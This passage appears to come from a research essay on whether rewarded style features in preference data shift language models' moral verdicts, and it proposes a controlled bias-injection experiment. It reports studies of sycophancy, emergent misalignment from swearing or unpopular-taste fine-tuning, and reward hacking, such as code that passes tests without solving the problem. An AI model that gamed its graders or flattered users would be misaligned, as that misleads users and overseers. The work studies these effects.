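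Each version of the experiment was also run only once. The variant with the computer-generated dilemmas sided with both parties 4.6 points more often than the main model, and the variant that trained the hidden reasoning as well as the answer did so 3.7 points more often. Both differences are larger than the main model's 1.3-point improvement over the original. They may come from the changes in method or from chance variation between runs, so the improvement is weak evidence of a real effect.

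Prompting sometimes had larger effects than training. With four selected examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict when the order changed in only 2.1 percent of ambiguous dilemmas, sided with both parties in 26.8 percent of conflicts, and accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts. So when a developer makes a model's style more decisive, sycophancy can stay stable or fall sharply, depending on the method.

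### Swearing and unpopular taste

Another group of experiments tests whether a narrow change to a model can affect its general character. In one form of this, called *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of data gives harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first observed it in models trained to write insecure code. That training data was itself harmful, but two forum reports from 2025 describe similar effects from data that was only rude or in bad taste.

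*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment that changed almost nothing but style. The author had Llama 3.1 8B write about topics from Wikipedia, then had another model add swear words without changing the facts. Two models screened the rewritten answers for hostility, speculation and other changes in content, leaving about 2,000. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the rewritten answers and another on the originals, then asked both models the questions from the insecure-code study.

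An automated judge rated many of the swearing model's answers as badly misaligned. The author read the 75 lowest-rated answers and considered only 10 clearly malicious and another 2 selfish. Most of the rest were rude but harmless, and the author thought they all fitted the character of a person who swears a lot. Because the author read only the lowest-rated answers, 10 in 75 is not the model's overall rate of malicious answers. The copy trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones.

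The judge's scores partly reflected the swearing. One answer to a bored user, a profane description of the Svalbard seed vault, scored 10 out of 100. Changing the judge and telling it to ignore profanity reduced the bias but did not remove it. A researcher relying on the automated scores would have mistaken much of the change in tone for a change in values.

But some of the content did change. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the swearing model often proposed policies such as a global minimum wage, a near-total ban on fossil fuels, or extreme redistribution of wealth. The report describes these as sincere far-left ideas that are unusual for a commercial model. If the polite copy proposed them less often, then training the model to swear also shifted its politics, although nothing in the rewritten answers was meant to be political. The report gives no counts for either copy,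 so the evidence for this shift is only suggestive.

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, changed a model's taste rather than its tone. Models already misaligned by other training tended to like unpopular music, art and atmospheres, so he tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to express such preferences when a user asked an open question about taste. On the questions from the insecure-code study, an average of 15.9 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

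For comparison, Woodruff trained a model to express popular preferences in the same contexts and with the same force. It gave notably fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on unpopular preferences. Unpopular preferences led to misaligned answers even when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length, and the results also held for Qwen 2.5 32B. The unpopularity of the preferences therefore seems to matter more than the habit of stating opinions.

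It is less clear that the model's values became worse. A commenter on the post asks whether it learned to say evil things or only unpopular ones. Accordion remixes are unpopular, but so are the belief that the earth is flat and the sale of fake handbags. The commenter suggests testing opinions that are unpopular but sensible, such as the view that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that had learned to be unpopular should still express these opinions, but a malicious one might not. Another commenter replies that some of the test questions ask for practical advice, where a bad answer can do harm, such as telling someone to clear a jammed pistol unsafely.

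### How far such data are from ordinary ratings

A common explanation for these results is that the model adopts a different character, or *persona*. OpenAI found that some misaligned models describe a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* is about fine-tuning on crude but harmless text. A commenter on it suggests that language models have seen many examples of how chat assistants talk, so training on text that no assistant would write may teach the model that it is playing a different character.

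If that is right, the effect depends on training data that differs from an assistant's usual answers. Ordinary ratings mostly favor the usual answers, since raters tend to reject rude ones and, almost by definition, don't share unpopular tastes. Woodruff's popular preferences are therefore a better comparison, and they caused less misalignment. A taste for lists or longer answers seems even less likely to suggest a malicious character.

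Warmth is a possible exception. A close friend is also a persona, and people expect friends to comfort them and avoid contradicting them. The persona account could therefore explain why warm models made more errors, without implying that they had become malicious. It would also give a reason to expect a friendly model to be lenient about the user's conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a related explanation, that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations from which models learn.

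Data about *reward hacking* are closer to the problem of biased ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and one of the misaligned models that Woodruff examined had learned from examples of it. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, and 100 of the tasks are in coding. On the coding tasks, a program that passes the tests without solving the problem counts as a hack.

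Padding a moral answer to please a rater who likes length could also count as reward hacking. But in ordinary preference data, most long answers also try to help the user, and raters prefer many of them for that reason. Training on a collection of hacks could teach a model to exploit whoever is grading it, while training on ordinary ratings might only teach it to write more. Evidence that reward hacking generalizes would therefore not show that a mild preference for length does too.

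OpenAI also reports that a small amount of further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment, even with data unrelated to what caused it. Commercial models receive much more training after any one batch of examples, so a change of persona from a few odd ratings might not last. A bias that appears throughout the ratings would be harder to undo, because later training would keep reinforcing it.

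### Which step each experiment tests

The experiments cover different parts of the route from a rater's taste, through the reward and the policy's style, to a verdict.

| Experiment | What training used | What stayed the same | Step tested | Missing for moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Warm versions of ordinary answers | Conversations and, as instructed, facts | From style to factual content | Ratings, and cases with moral verdicts |
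| Argument quality | A reward from the model's own comparisons | Dilemmas and assigned moral theories | From a judge's taste to style, and then to consistency | Human raters, and the direction of verdicts |
| Swearing | Encyclopedic answers with profanity added | Topics and, as instructed, facts | From style to general character | Ratings, and counts of stances |
| Unpopular taste | Stated preferences in art and music | Contexts and force of expression | From non-moral opinions to general character | Ratings, and verdicts on fixed cases |

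Together, these results do not establish that a judge's taste can alter a model's content, because they concern different styles. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed that a judge's taste can change a model's style, and Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a change in style can alter content. But warmth made models agree with users more, while the commanding style left sycophancy about the same and made verdicts less dependent on the order of the options. To connect the results, a study would have to show that a judge's taste for one feature strengthens that feature in the model, and that this change alters content. A reward for warmth might produce milder warmth than imitation did, with less effect on content, and a reward for a commanding tone might change verdicts that nobody counted.

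## An experiment that would decide the question

To test the whole process from ratings to verdicts, researchers would have to reward one surface feature and see which acts the trained model judges wrong. A *bias-injection experiment* does this by comparing the verdicts of copies of a model that differ only in whether the ratings used to train them reward the feature. Nobody seems to have published or registered such an experiment on moral verdicts that also controls how often the feature and a given verdict occur together.

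Brazilek and Dunn (2026) came closest to running this experiment in *Assert, don't describe*. They prepared 1,000 matched pairs of short passages about animals, each pair differing in one of ten features, such as hedging or emotion words. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They did this with five random seeds on both Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They then gave each copy 50 questions, each with a pro-animal answer and an opposing answer in nearly the same vocabulary, and compared the two answers' average log probability per token.

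Training on hedged passages left a weaker preference for the pro-animal answers than training on assertive ones, by 0.142 on Llama and 0.095 on Mistral. So the manner of a text can affect a model's stance, though the passages also differed in content, since "there is an animal trapped" is a stronger claim than "possibly trapped". The copies learned by imitating text, not from ratings. The training changed the strength of the preference without reversing it. A positive score means that the model favours the pro-animal answers on average. Llama's score was 0.77 before training, 0.66 after hedged passages and 0.81 after assertive ones.

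### Twelve versions of the training

The researchers would start every copy from one checkpoint, a model saved after supervised fine-tuning. They would run 12 versions of the training, or *arms*, one for each combination of four rewarded features and three style–stance correlations. The features are length, warmth, hedging, and a placebo with no plausible connection to morality, such as ending every answer with "That is my answer."

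Each training question asks whether an act is permissible, and no user gives an opinion. Every pair sets an answer with the feature against one without it. A simple rule replaces the rater and picks the answer with the feature in 70 percent of pairs, at random, whatever the verdicts are. The three correlations differ only in how often each kind of answer says "permissible":

| Correlation | With the feature | Without the feature | Among chosen answers | Among rejected answers |
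|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 70% | 42% | 58% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive | 70% | 30% | 58% | 42% |

In the positive arm, "permissible" is more common among the chosen answers even though the rule doesn't take verdicts into account. Human raters might have moral views of their own, so choosing answers by a rule makes the cause clearer. With a rule in place of raters, the experiment can show how a taste affects a model but not how common the taste is among raters.

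Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) varied a correlation in a similar way in *Alignment Tampering*, and found that rewarding quality also amplified an unrelated bias only when the two were correlated.

Several models should write the answers, and each should write every combination of feature and verdict. If one model wrote all the warm answers and another all the plain ones, the copies might learn the first model's other habits along with its warmth. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such accidental features emerge more easily when the pairs come from only a few models. The models should also rewrite both answers in each pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

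### Why the experiment needs a placebo

Almost any further training can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both moved away from the original model's political answers in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side.

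The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, with near certainty, while both copies sometimes answered 1. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, the low ratings would have looked like conservatism learned from football. Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions of any kind, or may have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1, the Southern copy sometimes replied that the rating should have been 9.

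The results from Brazilek and Dunn illustrate the same problem. Llama's preference for the pro-animal answers fell from 0.77 to 0.66 after training on passages with emotion words, and to 0.49 after training on matched passages without them. The emotion words seem to have weakened the preference when 0.66 is compared with the score before training, but they preserved some of it when compared with the proper control, the matched passages.

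Varying the placebo's correlation with the verdict is also useful. If the sign-off shifts verdicts as much as warmth does when each is correlated with "permissible", the shift comes from the correlation rather than from the meaning of warmth. A sign-off comes after the verdict, though, whereas warmth usually begins before it, so a fixed opening line would be a fairer placebo. Researchers might test both.

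### Making the training equally strong

The rule gives every feature the same 70 percent win rate, but a model may still learn a sign-off faster than warmth. To make the training comparably strong across features, the researchers could stop each run when its KL divergence from the checkpoint reaches a preset value.

This works badly if the features start at very different frequencies. Suppose the checkpoint hedges in half of its answers but uses the sign-off in only 1 of 10,000. Raising hedging to 90 percent of answers requires a KL divergence of about 0.37 per answer, while raising the sign-off to 90 percent requires about 8.0. If every run stopped at 8, the copies trained to hedge would have far more room for other changes than the placebo copies. Each feature should therefore appear in about half of the example answers used to make the checkpoint, independently of the verdict.

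Even then, equal KL divergence does not guarantee equal side effects. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence on the new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), however, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) even found negative correlations on one dataset, though from only six data points for each model and task. The researchers should therefore also compare the copies when 90 percent of each copy's answers have the rewarded feature, and give each copy a standard knowledge test.

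### Measuring the direction of the verdict

The main outcome is the share of answers that call the act permissible, among those that give a verdict, on dilemmas that did not appear in training. Let $V_{f,c}$ be this share for the copies trained on feature $f$ with correlation $c$. Two comparisons then matter most:

$$D_f = V_{f,0} - V_{\text{placebo},0}, \qquad C_f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_{f,+} - V_{f,-}\right)$$

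$D_f$ is the effect of rewarding the feature when it is uncorrelated with either verdict. $C_f$ is the effect of the correlation. If the share is 56 percent in the positive arm and 46 percent in the negative one, $C_f$ is 5 points. Any side effect shared by both arms cancels out. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts by pointing the same cue towards each option in turn.

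The researchers would ask every copy for plain answers of a fixed length and otherwise follow the working test for a changed verdict. Because matching the style hides reweighting, they should also collect answers in each copy's usual style and compare any shift with the shift the reweighting formula predicts from the checkpoint's answers.

Warmth might make a model more lenient about lying and stricter about neglecting a parent, with no change overall. The researchers should therefore choose the types of dilemma in advance and report $D_f$ for each type.

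A model other than the trained copies should label the answers. In the study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, hedged or indirect advice fell by 19.3 points when each model scored its own answers, but by only 10.6 points when the larger Gemma model scored them.

### How many dilemmas and training runs

Suppose the placebo copies call the act permissible 50 percent of the time, and the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80 percent *power*. The number of independent judgments per arm is then

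$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

or roughly 1,600. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent.

Repeated answers to one dilemma are not independent in this sense. Asking about the friend's theft 1,600 times would measure the verdict on that case very precisely but reveal almost nothing about other cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, ignoring the grouping made the standard error three times too small, as if there were nine times as much data.

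Miller's formula for the number of dilemmas takes account of repeated answers and of the fact that both models answer the same dilemmas:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers each model gives to a dilemma, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to a single dilemma vary, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies across dilemmas.

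For illustration, suppose that each copy's rates of saying "permissible" are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across dilemmas, and that the correlation between two copies' rates is 0.8. Then $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are both 1/6 and $\omega^2$ is 1/30, which gives:

| Dilemmas | Answers to each | Answers per copy | Smallest difference detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 12 points |
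| 210 | 10 | 2,100 | 5 points |
| 628 | 2 | 1,256 | 5 points |
| 1,152 | 1 | 1,152 | 5 points |

The 680 ambiguous dilemmas in the MoralChoice collection would be enough with two answers each, as long as the dilemmas are not variations on a smaller number of cases.

Two training runs on identical data can produce different verdicts. If the share of "permissible" verdicts has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between identical runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes about seven runs per arm, and somewhat more after accounting for error from the choice of dilemmas. Using more dilemmas cannot make up for too few runs. Eight runs in each of 12 arms would total 96, which is realistic for small models, since Brazilek and Dunn did 200, though with much less text in each.

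The researchers should also register their main comparisons in advance. Twelve arms allow 66 pairwise comparisons, and if nothing had any effect, about three would still look significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this with Holm's method, which first requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. Meeting that first threshold with 80 percent power would take more than twice as many dilemmas as a single uncorrected test if there were 66 comparisons, and about 60 percent more if there were seven ($C_f$ for all four features and $D_f$ for the three that are not placebos).

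### When the experiment can show that there is no effect

A difference that is not statistically significant could be zero, or it could be real but too small for the experiment to detect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and nearly all of them relied only on a non-significant result.

An experiment can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can rule out effects above a chosen size. In an *equivalence test*, the researchers first choose bounds, for example 5 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +5 or more and the other against a shift of −5 or less. If they can reject both shifts, they conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 points. In practice, they check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

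Lakens's example concerns an irrelevant influence on moral judgment. In a small study, people exposed to organic food judged others far more harshly (d = 0.81). In a replication with 184 people, judgments averaged 5.25 without the food and 5.22 with it on a 7-point scale. This result was enough to reject effects larger than 0.384 points, but not smaller ones.

If a copy's verdicts shift by 1 point and the 90 percent interval runs from −2 to 4, the researchers can rule out a 5-point effect. If the interval runs from −4 to 6, they can't rule out either a 5-point effect or no effect. An interval from 2 to 4 would indicate a real but negligible shift, since it excludes both 0 and 5.

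When rates are near 50 percent, a 5-point difference is d = 0.1. To rule out a difference that large with 80 percent power, Lakens gives a sample of 1,713 independent observations per group, slightly more than the 1,570 needed to detect one. Narrowing the equivalence bounds to 2 points would require about 10,700 per group. The researchers must choose the bounds before they see the results, since otherwise they could widen them until the test succeeded.

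### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely explanation | What a debunker could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts shift even at zero correlation, and more than with the placebo | The feature changes the model's judgment or character, or the checkpoint already linked it to a verdict | Ratings that reward this feature can change verdicts even if the preference data are balanced |
| Verdicts shift only when feature and verdict are correlated | The model learned the verdict as a proxy for the feature | Verdicts are suspect if the real preference data have a similar correlation |
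| The amount of hedging changes, but the direction of the verdicts does not | Training changed how often or how firmly the model commits itself | The model's confidence is suspect, but not its view of which acts are wrong |
| The placebo shifts verdicts as much as the feature does | Further training has general side effects, or any correlated feature would do | The feature itself is not to blame |
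| Any shift is within the preset bounds | The feature has little influence at this strength of training | Nothing, unless an influence below the bounds is enough |
| The interval includes both zero and one of the bounds | The experiment was too small | Nothing yet |

Which of these results supports a debunking argument depends on how much influence the argument requires. If any influence is enough, no experiment could refute the argument, because none can show an influence of exactly zero. If the usual verdict has to change, the researchers would count the dilemmas on which the majority answer switched sides. In the third case, only someone who, like Andow, worries about the strength of a judgment as well as its content would have reason to object.

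A 5-point shift in the average can't be compared directly with the 20 percent instability that Demaree-Cotton was inclined to accept, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If 15 percent of verdicts became more lenient and 10 percent became stricter, 25 percent would have changed, but the average would have moved by only 5 points. For a fair comparison, the researchers should count how often a trained copy and a placebo copy disagree about a dilemma, and see how far this exceeds the disagreement between two placebo copies.

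### The correlation in real preference data

If verdicts shift only when a surface feature correlates with moral stance in the preference data, the experiment alone can't show whether any commercial model is affected. A second study would have to measure that correlation in the preference data developers actually use.

Most existing measurements relate style to the raters' choices instead. Oprea and Bâra found that being chosen had a correlation of about 0.02 with positive sentiment and about −0.01 with politeness. These figures suggest that raters rewarded neither feature much on average, but they don't show whether the polite answers recommended different acts. Wang and colleagues related style to people's preferences using the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The same coefficient could relate hedging to verdicts, but calculating it over a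 whole dataset would mix different questions together.

As a simple alternative, the researchers could take pairs of answers to moral questions in which only one answer hedges and the verdicts differ, then count how often the hedged answer is the one that says "permissible". With no correlation, this should happen in half of these pairs. In the experiment's positive arm, it happens in 84 percent. If the figure in real data were 55 percent, the 70-to-30 split would be much too strong, and the experiment should include an arm with the weaker correlation.

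The researchers would need about 785 of these pairs to distinguish 55 percent from 50, and such pairs may be rare. If 2 percent of the pairs in a dataset concerned moral questions and a tenth of those differed in both respects, the researchers would need almost 400,000 pairs to find enough, more than twice the 160,800 in Anthropic's public dataset.

Commercial developers also keep most of their current preference data private, and the public collections may not resemble it. However, the study would need only two numbers from a developer for each feature and type of question: how many pairs differed in both the feature and the verdict, and in how many of those the answer with the feature said "permissible". An outside auditor could check the labels on a sample. Publishing these counts would not reveal any user's conversation, though a developer might still hesitate to release numbers that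 critics could use against its model.

### From small open models to frontier models

A university team would probably run the experiment on open models with a few billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones. In Brazilek and Dunn's study, the effect of assertive certainty was 0.192 on the 1-billion-parameter model and only 0.013 on the 7-billion-parameter one, while the effect of describing severe harm was about the same on both (0.103 and 0.110). Scaling both effects by the same factor therefore wouldn't correct for model size. The two models also came from different families, and Brazilek and Dunn suspect that 100 short passages were barely enough to affect the larger one.

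Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models tended to rely less on style, which gives some reason to expect smaller effects in frontier models. But larger AI judges may apply their biases more consistently. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated their test of the judge with the larger Gemma model, which failed to pick a consistent winner in only 10.7 percent of pairs, compared with about a third for the small model. When they did pick a consistent winner, the two models agreed with people about equally often. If a large judge is biased toward warmth, its choices will contain less random noise to dilute that bias.

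A null result from a small model also would not rule out an effect in larger ones. The small model might fail to apply what it learned about one moral question to another, while a larger model that generalizes better could apply the same unwanted lesson to more questions. Frontier models also go through more training than this experiment includes, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

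The researchers could learn more by repeating a few arms on three or four sizes of one model family, using the same preference pairs. If $C_f$ fell from 8 points to 4 and then to 1 as the models grew, a debunker would need a reason to expect a large effect in frontier models. If it stayed at 8, developers would have good reason to run the positive and negative arms for that feature on one of their own checkpoints.
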